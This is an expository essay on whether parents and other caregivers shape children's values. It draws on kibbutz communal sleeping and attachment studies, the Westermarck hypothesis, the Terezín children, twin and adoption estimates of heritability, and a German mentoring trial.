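Children in bad orphanages have no parents, but they usually also have nobody who responds promptly or stays for long. To find out whether parents themselves are necessary, researchers need to study children who received good care mainly from other people. Children raised in Israeli kibbutzim come close to fitting that description. For most of the twentieth century, these cooperative communities raised their children together, in houses separate from their parents' homes.

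### Life in the children's house

A kibbutz has a few hundred members, who work for the community in return for housing, food and other necessities. According to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), the founders wanted to free women from child care, weaken the authority of fathers, bring up people suited to communal life and keep the children safe. In the early settlements, the children lived in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults slept in tents and rationed their own food.

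Before the 1940s, two or three caregivers looked after 12 to 18 children, fed the babies on a strict schedule and restricted parents' visits. Care later became more generous, and by the 1970s there was one adult for every three toddlers. By then, a mother kept her baby at home for about three months, then brought it to the infants' house and came back during the day to feed it. Trained caregivers gradually took over, and from the child's second year they did much of the work of teaching children to share, play and behave at the table.

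Kibbutz children spent two to four hours with their parents in the late afternoon and evening (Shor and Simchai, 2009, *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*). The parents then took them back to the children's house and put them to bed. Overnight, two women on a weekly rotation watched over every child under 12 in the kibbutz, making rounds and listening through intercoms. The psychoanalyst Shapira Berman, who grew up this way, remembers beautiful days but nights of loneliness and "almost pure terror".

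Some members had doubts about communal sleeping as early as the 1950s. As the kibbutzim grew richer, they could afford larger family homes, and mothers led the campaign to have the children sleep in them. By the early 1990s, only 3 of the 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping.

### Nights without parents

In a 1985 study, 59 percent of 85 infants who slept communally were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75 percent of 36 infants in Israeli city day care. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) tested whether communal sleeping explained the difference by comparing two groups of kibbutz infants aged 14 to 22 months. Both groups spent their days in infants' houses, but 23 infants slept there and 25 slept at home. In the Strange Situation, 48 percent of the communal sleepers were securely attached, compared with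 80 percent of the home sleepers.

Both groups lived in kibbutzim, so communal life in general can't explain the gap. The groups were also similar in the quality of daytime care, temperament and how mothers and infants played together. It doesn't seem that parents chose communal sleeping because they cared less about their children. All the kibbutzim that still practised it voted to end it within about two years, and many had delayed only because they couldn't yet afford bigger homes.

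Sagi and colleagues think the infants found their mothers inconsistent, because their mothers comforted them all afternoon but never came at night. Infants who slept communally cried about ten times a week at night, and the woman who came was often unfamiliar. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why 67 percent of the infants in the 1985 study were securely attached to their fathers, about the usual rate, even though fathers were absent at night too. The 1994 study was also small, so by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 58 percentage points.

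Even if communal sleeping did make attachments less secure, about half of these infants were securely attached and the others were still attached to someone, whereas few of the Bucharest infants had fully attached to anyone. Security only weakly predicts kindness in ordinary families, so we shouldn't expect communal sleeping to have done much damage to the children's values.

### How the children turned out

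When most of the children from the 1985 study were five, researchers assessed their social and emotional development. Children who had been securely attached to their caregiver in the infants' house tended to be more empathic, independent and purposeful in kindergarten. Security with the mother or father predicted none of these traits. Aviezer and colleagues suggest that a relationship formed among other children best predicts how a child behaves among other children, so the parents may have mattered more in settings that nobody tested. The result is still evidence that someone other than a parent can provide a bond that matters for empathy.

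The weak point of kibbutz care was caregiver turnover, which a 1969 survey found to be between a quarter and a third each year. At 30 percent a year, if every caregiver were equally likely to leave, only about a third would remain after three years. Unlike orphanage staff, however, caregivers who changed jobs usually remained neighbours, and the children's parents stayed throughout.

Bruno Bettelheim's *The Children of the Dream* (1969) is the best-known account of the adults these children became. Bettelheim, a psychologist, thought they functioned well and were loyal to their group, but were emotionally flat and less capable of intimacy. He had no comparison group and, like other early observers, relied on impressions. Someone who expects people raised communally to lack deep feelings could easily mistake reserve towards a visitor for flatness.

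Albert Rabin's research was more systematic. In the 1950s he compared kibbutz children with children from a moshav, a semi-cooperative village where families lived together. The kibbutz infants were somewhat behind in social and verbal development, but the difference had disappeared by age ten. When Rabin and Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi interviewed the same people 20 years later, the two groups were very similar in education, in how they functioned as spouses, and in how much they identified with their parents. But the kibbutz group seemed somewhat less able to form intimate friendships, so Bettelheim may have been partly right.

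None of this directly measures what the adults valued. Other researchers noted that delinquency and drug abuse were rare among kibbutz children, but that may be partly because they lived in small communities where everyone knew them. Still, people who managed marriage and work about as well as their neighbours probably grew up with normal concern for others.

### Does communal rearing make people cooperative?

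The kibbutz founders wanted children not just to develop normal values but to put the group first. Economists have used a game played for real money to test how willing kibbutz members are to cooperate. Two anonymous players can each take money from an envelope containing 100 shekels. Whatever they leave grows by half, and they split it equally. If they try to take more than 100 shekels in total, both get nothing.

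If both players take nothing, the 100 shekels become 150 and each gets 75. If one takes 50 and the other takes nothing, the remaining 50 becomes 75, so the first player ends up with 87.5 and the other with 37.5. As long as the two together take no more than 100, each extra shekel a player takes gains him a quarter of a shekel and costs his partner three-quarters. Taking little is therefore a reasonable measure of cooperation, though how much a player takes also depends on what he expects his partner to do.

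In *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias*, Ruffle and Sosis (2006) found that kibbutz members cooperated more with anonymous kibbutz members than with city residents. When their partner came from the city, they cooperated exactly as much as city residents did. In Schwartz's terms, this looks more like benevolence towards one's own group than universalism.

Even kibbutz members' extra cooperation with each other may have little to do with childhood. People who like cooperating tend to be drawn to a kibbutz, and someone who grew up there and dislikes it can leave. Ruffle and Sosis conclude that this self-selection explains most of the members' cooperativeness, much more than growing up or living in a kibbutz does.

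Adult life may also shape values. In Sosis and Ruffle's *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2004), members of religious kibbutzim cooperated more than members of secular ones, and men who prayed together three times a day cooperated most. Praying together may strengthen men's commitment to the group, or the most committed men may be more likely to pray together.

Researchers could isolate the effect of rearing by comparing members who grew up in children's houses with members who grew up at home in kibbutzim that never had communal sleeping. Both groups would come from similar cooperative communities, although people in both could still have left. Without such a comparison, the games are poor evidence that a communal childhood produces communal values.

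### Why did classmates seldom marry?

Kibbutz children from the same peer group rarely married each other, and many scientists have taken this as evidence of an innate aversion. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people are naturally averse to sex with anyone they lived closely with from early childhood. This would normally prevent inbreeding, because the other children in the home are usually siblings. But Westermarck thought people couldn't recognize relatives by instinct. If so, those raised in a children's house would develop the same aversion to unrelated classmates, much as a chick can come to follow a box instead of its mother.

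Two studies found that people raised in the same kibbutz peer group rarely married each other. A textbook from Pearson describes a study by the sociologist Yonina Talmon of 125 couples from three kibbutzim, none of whom had grown up together from birth in the same peer group. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher then examined 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and found 14 between members of the same group. He estimated that if people had chosen partners at random, about 4 percent of the marriages, or about 111, would have been within the group.

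None of the 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years, so Shepher concluded that the aversion forms by age six. But *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that 12 of them had shared a group only after age three, so the data would also fit a sensitive period ending at three, and 14 couples are too few to settle the matter. John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data and found about as many marriages as one would expect, given how many other partners were available.

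Marriage is a poor measure of attraction, since most kibbutz members did military service and met many other people before they married. Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in communal education. A third recalled strong attraction to at least one peer from their group, and another 20 percent recalled moderate attraction. Most of the rest were indifferent, and only two people described aversion. Memories of adolescence can be wrong, but many interviewees said the kibbutz disapproved of such feelings, so they had more reason to hide attraction than to invent it.

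Only three interviewees had had consensual sex with a peer. Half of the interviewees mentioned not wanting to harm the group, and many women found boys their own age immature. One woman who dated a classmate in her twenties recalled people asking whether it was incest. The avoidance may therefore have come partly from social rules, which Shepher had believed did not exist.

A later survey seems to support Westermarck for men but not for women. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel asked 49 people raised in kibbutzim how they would feel about sex with each of their peers, on a scale from −10 to 10. Men's ratings averaged about −2 in one sample and −1.4 in the other, and were lower for women they had lived with longer. Women tended to be more attracted to peers they had lived with longer, the opposite of what Westermarck predicted.

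*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) argues that the interviews and the survey are compatible. A man who rates one woman at 8 and six others at −3 gives an average rating of about −1.4, but he would tell an interviewer that he was attracted to a peer. The survey also asked about current feelings, often many years after the group had broken up.

The people in the survey also judged sex between siblings to be far more wrong than sex between classmates, with average ratings of 3.8 and 8.9 on a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so if only time together mattered, they should have objected at least as strongly to sex between classmates. The incest taboo, which they learned like everyone else, probably explains some of the difference. They may also have used other cues to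 recognize their siblings, such as seeing their mother care for a new baby.

Marriages in Taiwan provide better support for Westermarck. Some families there adopted a small girl and raised her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied more than 14,000 marriages and found that couples who first met on their wedding day had 25 percent more children than couples who had grown up together, and divorced much less often. The effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before age three. The families wanted these marriages, so disapproval can't be the whole explanation. But they often treated the adopted girls worse than their sons, so the girls might have resented their future husbands. The couples who grew up together still had more than four children on average, which suggests weaker attraction rather than disgust.

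Growing up with someone probably reduces sexual attraction to them, and a child's surroundings probably determine whom this affects. But the kibbutz evidence for this is much weaker than its fame suggests, and a general lack of interest does not amount to an aversion strong enough to explain the incest taboo.

### Many caregivers at once

Kibbutz child care was unusual mainly because infants slept away from their parents. Aviezer and colleagues cite a survey of 183 societies, none of which did this. Many cultures, though, share the care of babies during the day. In the 1980s, Edward Tronick, Gilda Morelli and Steve Winn observed the Efe, who live by hunting and gathering in the forests of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About 14 people looked after a typical Efe baby in its first 18 weeks. By the end of that period, the baby spent more than half of the day with people other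 than its mother, and other women sometimes breastfed it, but it slept with its mother at night.

An Efe baby's fourteen caregivers were relatives and neighbours who knew the baby and would still be there when it could walk, unlike the ever-changing staff of the St Petersburg baby homes. Several familiar people can respond to a baby faster than one busy mother can, but strangers who keep being replaced never learn what a particular baby's crying means. If Bowlby was right that human infants are adapted to life in small foraging groups, they may be adapted to having several caregivers, as long as those caregivers stay.

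These observations don't directly show how shared care affects values. Being cared for by many people may help teach forager children to trust many people. But foragers also typically share food widely, and children could learn the same trust from watching adults share meat every week.

### Six children from Terezín

In 1951, Anna Freud and Sophie Dann described six children who had grown up with almost no stable adult care. They were German Jews whose parents the Nazis had murdered. They had reached the Terezín concentration camp before they turned one and lived in a ward for motherless children, where the prisoners who cared for them had little food or time to give. After the war the six came to England, and in October 1945, when they were three or nearly four, they moved into a country house where Dann worked.

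At first the children destroyed toys and furniture, and were indifferent or hostile to the adults, hitting and biting them and spitting at them. But they were devoted to one another. They got upset when anyone separated them, even briefly, and at meals they often made sure the others had food before they ate. When one boy cried because there was no more cake, two of the girls gave him what was left of theirs. On a beach, a boy who was terrified of the waves ran towards them to pull one of the girls back. Over the following year the children also grew attached to some of the adults and began to show them the same consideration.

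The six children lived together, so they count as only one case, and the people who recorded their behaviour were also looking after them. Some adults in the camp had presumably been kind to them. But small children who face something frightening to protect a friend, or give away their own cake, clearly care about somebody. They developed that concern without a parent to teach it, after years of hunger in a camp where adults kept disappearing.

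Kibbutz children looked after each other too. *History of a Passé Future*, in the Jewish Review of Books, quotes a memoir by Yael Neeman, who recalls waking before dawn at age four to help change a boy's wet sheets so that the caregiver wouldn't find them and humiliate him.

### What other people can provide

Trained caregivers seem able to do most of a parent's daytime work, including much of the teaching about how to treat other people. A child probably doesn't need one main caregiver if several familiar people respond reliably. It is harder for a rota of near-strangers to replace the comfort of a familiar person at night, although nobody has shown that lacking this comfort changes what children later value. Other children can provide affection and someone to care about, but three-year-olds can't provide each other with food or teach each other much about the world.

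Children seem to need lasting relationships much more than they need to be raised mainly by their parents. Kibbutz children saw their parents every day, Efe babies had their mothers and a circle of familiar adults, and the Terezín children had one another. So the kibbutz evidence can't show what would happen to children who had excellent professional care from birth but no parents. The St Petersburg home with stable caregivers came closer to those conditions, but only for the first few years of life.

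## Does ordinary parenting shape adult values?

Most children, unlike the orphans, have a few adults who feed them, know them well and stay. But ordinary homes still differ. Some parents are patient and others shout, and some take their children to church every week while others never mention God. According to the differences claim, such contrasts help explain why adults differ in their values.

Parents and their children tend to hold similar values. This alone is little proof that parenting shapes values, because most parents supply a child's genes as well as the home. Behaviour geneticists study twins and adoptees to separate the two influences.

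### How twin and adoption studies work

Identical twins have almost the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes are a likely reason.

To quantify this, researchers divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is heritability. C is the shared environment, meaning everything other than genes that makes people raised in the same family alike. E is the non-shared environment, meaning everything other than genes that makes them differ, including chance and measurement error.

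Identical twins have all of A and C in common, so the correlation between them (rMZ) equals A + C. Fraternal twins have only half of A in common, so their correlation (rDZ) equals A/2 + C. Rearranging gives three formulas:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a measure of kindness and fraternal twins at 0.25. Then the share of variance due to genes (A) is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, the share due to shared environment (C) is (2 × 0.25) − 0.45 = 0.05, and the share due to non-shared environment and measurement error (E) is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

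Adoption studies estimate C more directly. If two children raised in the same adoptive family are genetically unrelated, any correlation between them comes from the home and its surroundings. In the example, that correlation would be 0.05. Full siblings raised in different families would correlate at 0.20, almost as strongly as siblings raised together.

C (the shared environment) includes the neighbourhood and the school as well as parenting, but it leaves out anything parents do that affects one child and not the other, which counts as E (the nonshared environment). *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* credits Loehlin and Nichols with discovering how much E matters. By its account, they found that the environment explained at least half of the differences in personality but did almost nothing to make twins alike.

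### Where the estimates can go wrong

The formulas are simple because they rest on strong assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins don't have more similar surroundings just because they are identical | People dress them alike and treat them as a unit | A too high, C too low |
| Couples are no more alike than random pairs | Conservatives marry conservatives, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes | A too low, C too high |
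| The effects of genes simply add up | Some genes matter only in combination, and fraternal twins seldom share whole combinations | A too high, C too low |
| Genes have the same effects in every home | Strictness changes some children and not others | A too high |
| Agencies place adoptees at random | Babies of better-off mothers go to richer families | Genes and homes get mixed up |

Critics attack the first assumption most, and they often misread it. Suppose a boy's genes make him stubborn, and his parents are strict with him as a result. An identical twin would probably be stubborn too and get the same strictness. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025) that this does not violate the assumption, because heritability by definition includes effects that genes have through other people. The assumption fails only if people treat the twins alike because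 they know the twins are identical. Studies of families in which the parents are mistaken about which kind of twins they have suggest that the assumption is roughly right.

A small failure still matters when C is small. If special treatment raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.40 to 0.45 in the example, the true figures would be 0.30 for A and 0.10 for C, and the formulas would have underestimated the effect of the shared environment by half.

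The formulas can also give impossible results with real data. In the German study of children's values by Kandler and colleagues, identical twins correlated at 0.49 in how much they valued achievement, and same-sex fraternal twins at only 0.04. The formulas then put A at 0.90 and C at −0.41, but a share of the differences cannot be negative. Combinations of genes may partly explain this result, but chance may too, since opposite-sex fraternal twins in the same study correlated at 0.20. Twin estimates are therefore best treated as rough, and they are more convincing when adoption studies agree with them.

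### What twins and their parents value

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, which is too wide a range to put much trust in any single figure. Shared environment generally had weaker effects, while non-shared environment contributed to every value.

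Kandler and colleagues studied 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and, unlike most researchers in this area, included their parents. On the dimension that runs from caring for others to pursuing one's own success, genes accounted for 47 percent of the differences between children, and non-shared environment accounted for the rest. If parents and children were alike only because of their genes, the correlation between them should be about 0.24, or slightly more because couples tend to be alike. The correlations were only 0.14 to 0.19, so there was no extra resemblance to attribute to the parents' example. Across eight separate values, parents' non-genetic influence accounted for about 1 percent of the differences after correction for measurement error.

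This result is surprising because the children still lived at home, where a parent's influence should be easiest to see. But the calculation assumes that the same genes affect values at 9 and at 40. If partly different genes matter at the two ages, genes would make parents and children less alike than calculated, and some of their similarity could come from upbringing.

In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) studied even younger children. They had 174 pairs of Israeli seven-year-olds sort cartoons by how important the pictured goal was to them. Genes accounted for 29 percent of the differences in concern for others and 47 percent of those in self-enhancement, and shared environment had no detectable effect on either. For openness to change, shared environment accounted for 19 percent of the differences and genes for none. With so few pairs, this contrast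 may not replicate.

We can't tell from children's answers what happens to adults, so a Norwegian study of 708 complete pairs of twins aged 56 to 71 is especially useful. Most had presumably left their parents' homes some forty years earlier. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, estimated the following shares.

| Trait | Genes (A) | Shared environment (C) | Non-shared environment (E) |
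|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Trust in other people | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Anxious attachment | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Avoidant attachment | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Social dominance | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Authoritarianism | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Authoritarianism here means a preference for obedience and tradition, and social dominance means a preference for some groups ranking above others. Authoritarianism was the only trait for which the estimated effect of shared environment was clearly above zero. For altruism, the plausible range for this effect was 0 to 0.26, so the childhood home could have had no lasting effect or a fairly substantial one.

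The altruism scale was also poor. It asked about five specific acts, such as giving blood or pushing a stranger's car out of the snow, and the answers correlated so weakly with one another that more than half of the variation in scores could be measurement error. Measurement error counts as non-shared environment, so most of that 0.60 may reflect the questionnaire, and a better one would raise both of the other shares.

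In the Norwegian data, insecurely attached adults trusted other people somewhat less, as attachment theory predicts, but the link was mostly genetic. The same genes seem to make some people both uneasy in close relationships and wary of strangers, so little of the link seems to have come from early care, at least in this sample.

### Politics and religion

Twentieth-century thinkers such as Theodor Adorno blamed authoritarianism on harsh parents. Couples tend to agree about politics, which inflates the estimated effect of shared environment (C) in an ordinary twin study. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, allowed for this by including parents and other siblings from 1,440 German twin families. They still found that parents passed on authoritarianism by non-genetic means, but found no such effect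 for social dominance.

That doesn't vindicate Adorno's claim that strict parenting produces authoritarian adults. *Authoritarianism revisited* (McCourt et al., 1999) compared people's authoritarianism with descriptions of their childhood homes. The two were related among people raised by biological relatives but not among adoptees, as one would expect if genes had produced the link. The studies are compatible if children absorb their parents' beliefs but are little affected by their parents' strictness.

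In one German twin study, surroundings that only the twins shared had no clear effect on authoritarianism at age 15, but a growing effect at about 21 and 27. This is hard to explain by parents, since the influence of home should be fading by then. Perhaps adult twins talk politics with each other or have friends in common.

Adoptees offer the cleanest test of whether parents' influence lasts, because they can't genetically inherit their adoptive parents' views. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021), Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. They found that both parents had passed on their views genetically and non-genetically for most of seven political attitudes. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the parents' environmental influence was greatest for political orientation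 and egalitarianism, the belief that people should be more equal. Egalitarianism is close to the value Schwartz calls universalism, so this is some of the best evidence that ordinary parents can influence an adult's values.

This finding seems to conflict with a 2012 review by Hatemi and McDermott, which Byrnes cites. They found a strong effect of shared environment on which party people identify with, but not on how liberal or conservative they are. Both findings could be right if the researchers measured political orientation differently, or if studies of adoptive families detect an influence that twin studies miss.

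The home has a larger and less disputed effect on religion. Which religion people belong to depends strongly on their shared environment. How much they value religion also depends on it, though probably less as they get older. A study by Button and colleagues, described by Uzefovsky and colleagues, found that shared environment accounted for 44 percent of the variation in religious values in adolescence and 37 percent in young adulthood, while heritability rose from 29 to 41 percent. *Childhood predictors of religious reading*, a survey of many countries, found that attending services as a child was the strongest predictor of reading sacred texts as an adult. But a survey like this can't separate the effect of a religious upbringing from that of an inherited leaning towards religion.

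Byrnes plausibly suggests that parents have more influence over choices their children would otherwise never have considered. Growing up in an obscure small town makes a person far more likely than average to live there later, because most people never learn that the town exists. Parents can likewise introduce a child to a faith or an unusual career. But every child discovers lying without help, tries it many times, and finds out whether it suits her. If this is right, parents should have more influence on which church or cause their children adopt than on whether they are honest or kind, and the evidence so far roughly fits.

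### Harsh parents and callous children

Researchers usually use callous-unemotional traits as a proxy for a lack of concern for others. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites a review of nine publications in which genes accounted for 42 to 68 percent of the differences in these traits. Parenting could explain some of the rest, but as with attachment, a link between harsh parents and callous children could come from shared genes or from the child's effect on the parent.

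Identical twins share their genes, so if one gets more shouting and fewer hugs and is also more callous, genes can't explain the difference. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (2021), Dotterer, Burt and colleagues found this pattern in 109 pairs of identical twins from a sample with an average age of 14. They had already found it in the same families when the children were 6 to 11.

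However, many of the study's results disappeared when one person described the parenting and another described the child. A mother who is fed up with one of her sons may rate him as colder and also report more fights with him. Even if the ratings are accurate, the colder twin may have provoked the harshness. Dotterer and colleagues cite a study in which harsher discipline at age 7 did not predict more callousness at 12 after the researchers accounted for how callous each twin already was.

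Adoption studies avoid the rater's bias when someone other than the rater observes the parents. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children and had observers watch the adoptive mothers when the children were 18 months old. According to *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion*, children whose mothers praised and encouraged them more became less callous by 27 months. Praise also offset the risk that some had inherited from a biological mother with a history of antisocial behaviour. This is good evidence that parents affect callousness in toddlers, but it covers only nine months. In a later review in *Annual Research Review*, Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025) suggest that a lack of warmth may matter particularly for callousness, while harshness is somewhat more strongly linked to bad behaviour in general.

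For adults, the nearest evidence concerns crime. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a study by Kendler and colleagues that used official conviction records for 18,070 adoptees. Crime among biological parents and siblings the adoptee had never lived with raised the odds of a conviction by a factor of 1.5, and crime in the adoptive family raised them by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. So the home a child grows up in can have a lasting effect on how they treat other people, although they may also have learned from a sibling or a neighbour, and many people break the law without being callous.

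### Harris and the peer group

The best-known case against parental influence comes from Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks. In *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), she argued that psychologists had assumed that parents shape their children's personalities, and then treated every correlation between parents and children as proof. She pointed out that most of their studies ignored both genes and the effects children have on parents. When researchers accounted for genes, they found that growing up in the same home made people hardly any more alike.

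Harris also argued that children learn separately how to behave in each setting. A firstborn may boss his sisters around at home and be timid at school. The children of immigrants speak to their parents in one language and to their friends in another, and they usually grow up with their friends' accent. Harris thought that what children learn outside their parents' home is what lasts, because they will spend their adult lives outside it.

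In Harris's theory, children sort themselves into groups, such as the girls of a school class, and take on the group's norms for behaviour, speech and dress. This makes them more alike in some ways, but they also become different as they compete for status within the group and acquire roles such as leader or clown. Parents can still influence the outcome by choosing where to live, and Harris accepted that they affect how happy a childhood is and how their children later feel about them.

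Her criticism of the older research was largely right, and behaviour geneticists still make it. The peer-group theory has much less support. If a neighbourhood's children strongly shaped one another's personalities, siblings who attend the same school should become more alike, and C would be larger than it is. Siblings of different ages may join different groups, but twins seldom do. Byrnes cites a review by Turkheimer and Waldron in which no measured difference in siblings' experiences, including their friendships, had an effect distinguishable from zero. Friends' influence is also hard to study because children choose their friends. Boys who like fighting find each other, and then look as if they learned it from each other.

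Some developmental psychologists objected that Harris went too far in dismissing parents' influence. Andrew Collins, Eleanor Maccoby and others replied in 2000 that, in experiments, training parents changed how their children behaved. Harris had already argued that such improvements mostly show up at home, as her theory predicts.

Another objection is that the same parenting may affect children differently. Kochanska's work suggests that gentle discipline strengthens the conscience of fearful toddlers and does little for bold ones. If the children's genes make them fearful or bold, a twin study will count this effect as genetic (A), because identical twins will respond to their parents in the same way and fraternal twins often won't. Parents could then have influence even though C is close to zero. In *No Two Alike* (2006), Harris pointed out that this can't explain why identical twins in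 one home turn out differently, since they have the same genes and the same parents. She was right, but the objection is about how much of parenting's effect may be counted in A. Byrnes cites a blogger's argument that large studies, including an adoption study of educational attainment, have found no such interactions. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for values.

### How much of heritability is genetic?

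Twin studies estimate that heritability averages about 50% across the traits studied. For years, researchers who measured DNA directly could account for only about half of that. Geneticists call this gap missing heritability. It matters for upbringing because some of what twin studies attribute to genes might come from the environment.

In November 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues published *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, the most detailed search so far. They used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain to examine 34 traits and diseases. On average, the DNA accounted for 88 percent of the heritability they estimated by comparing relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20.

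The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that the British study's result largely counts against the twin studies. The study's benchmark came from comparing relatives of varying closeness, which gives lower figures than comparing twins. In absolute terms, he calculates that genes explained about 30 percent of the differences in an average trait, compared with 50 to 60 percent in twin studies of similar traits.

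Gusev's case is strong because two other methods also gave averages of about 30 percent. One compares pairs of siblings. Siblings share half of their genes on average, but some pairs share a little more and others a little less, and if genes affect a trait, the pairs who share more should be more alike in it. The other method, used in Iceland, looks at which of the parents' genes each child received. Chance decides both how much siblings share and which genes a child receives, so neither method should mix up the effects of genes with those of the family's circumstances.

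These studies measured mostly physical traits, such as height and blood fats, and none measured values. For behaviour, the little evidence there is suggests that the effects of culture and geography can easily look like genetic effects. When Wainschtein's team adjusted for ancestry and for where people lived, the heritability of education and of one test of reasoning fell from 48–61 percent to 32–34 percent. The same adjustment made almost no difference to the heritability of height. Among about 80,000 pairs of siblings, the heritability of education was estimated at only 7.6 percent, but the margin of error was so large that the true figure could be zero or over 25 percent.

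Before these results came out, Byrnes had argued instead that the missing heritability of personality and mental health comes mostly from genes that act in combination, which most DNA studies overlook. Gusev replies that the sibling method would detect such combinations and on average found no sign of them. This reply is stronger for the traits the method has covered than for personality. Even among physical traits, body mass index may be an exception, with sibling estimates of its heritability at 39 to 55 percent, compared with 29 to 34 percent from the other two methods.

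The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer accepts that twin studies overestimated heritability, but in *Missing Heritability Revisited* he warns against treating 30 percent as its fixed value. Heritability depends on the population, he argues, and an average over many traits doesn't describe any one of them. He adds that nobody knows how genetic differences produce differences in human behaviour.

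If twin studies have overestimated the role of genes in values too, parenting doesn't necessarily account for the difference. Suppose the true A in the kindness example is 0.20 instead of 0.40, and the error arose because people treat identical twins alike. Shared environment (C) would then triple from 0.05 to 0.15 but remain the smallest of the three, while E would rise from 0.55 to 0.65. Adoption studies provide a separate limit on C because they don't rely on comparing the two kinds of twins. According to Byrnes, they usually find that the home has little effect on adult personality.

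### What a small C leaves open

Even if C is 0.05, parents may have effects worth caring about. The family's influence then has a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22 of the population's standard deviation. Moving a child from a home one standard deviation below average in its influence on kindness to a home one above would raise her expected kindness by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to take her from the middle of the population to about the 67th percentile. That difference is not negligible, though few parents could change their home's influence that much.

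C also depends on how common an experience is. Suppose that a proportion p of children suffer neglect, and that it lowers their concern for others by d = 2 standard deviations, an enormous effect. Neglect then adds p(1 − p)d² to a variance that would otherwise be 1.

| Children who suffer neglect | Variance added | Share of all differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 4% |
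| 10% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

In every row, neglect does the same harm to each child who suffers it. If only one child in a thousand is neglected, neglect explains 0.4 percent of the differences between people, which is too little for any twin study to detect. If every child is neglected, it explains none of the differences, although everyone is worse off. In practice the figure would be even lower, because severely neglectful parents seldom sign up for research and agencies try not to let them adopt. A C of zero is therefore compatible with everything the orphanage studies found, so Byrnes limits his conclusion about parents to reasonably common, middle-class ways of bringing up children.

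The same arithmetic supports Baumrind's reply to Scarr, because twin studies would also miss the benefits of a parenting skill that few parents have. Only an experiment that gives children something new, such as a mentor, can show whether the addition helps them.

C also leaves out differences between cultures, because nearly all of these studies took place within a single country, just as the twin study of English-speaking families left out the effect of which language a family speaks. It leaves out any effect that all parents have in common as well. Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents generally teach children to put benevolence above power, because a society needs this order to function. If nearly every parent tells a child to share and not to hit, those lessons could be essential to how the child turns out, and C would still be close to zero.

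## Can a better social environment make children more generous?

Researchers have given some children a mentor, a preschool place or different classmates, then tested how they treated other people to see whether they had become more generous. These children already had families, so the changes were much smaller than a move from an orphanage to a foster home.

### A year with a mentor

The best evidence comes from a German trial, which Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Formation of Prosociality*. In 2011 they wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged seven to nine. The trial included 590 interested families that had a low income, a single parent, or no parent qualified to enter university. The researchers picked 212 at random and offered each child a mentor for up to a year. The other 378 formed the control group.

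The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, from a programme called Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"). A mentor and child usually spent one afternoon a week together, cooking, making things, visiting a zoo or just talking. The average pair met 23 times, for a total of about 92 hours. About a quarter of the children in the mentor group never got a mentor, often because there were too few mentors or somebody moved away. As in the Bucharest trial, the researchers still counted these children in the group they were first assigned to, which shrinks the measured effect.

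After the year ended, the researchers measured three things:

- Giving: each child divided "stars", which bought toys, with children they would never meet. In one round the choice was between one star each and two for oneself. In the other two rounds the child could split six stars in any way, once with a child in a nearby city and once with a child in Africa who couldn't live with their parents. Charities passed the toys on to real children.
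- Trust: the child rated three statements, such as whether other people mean well.
- Helpfulness: the mother rated how far her child shared, helped people who were hurt, and was kind to younger children.

The mentor group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group on the three measures combined, with an uncertainty range of about 0.09 to 0.46. That brought them level with a separate group of children from better-off families. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations for trust, 0.20 for giving and 0.11 for helpfulness, though the difference in helpfulness could be due to chance. The average child gave away 39 percent of the stars, and mentoring raised giving by about 3 percentage points.

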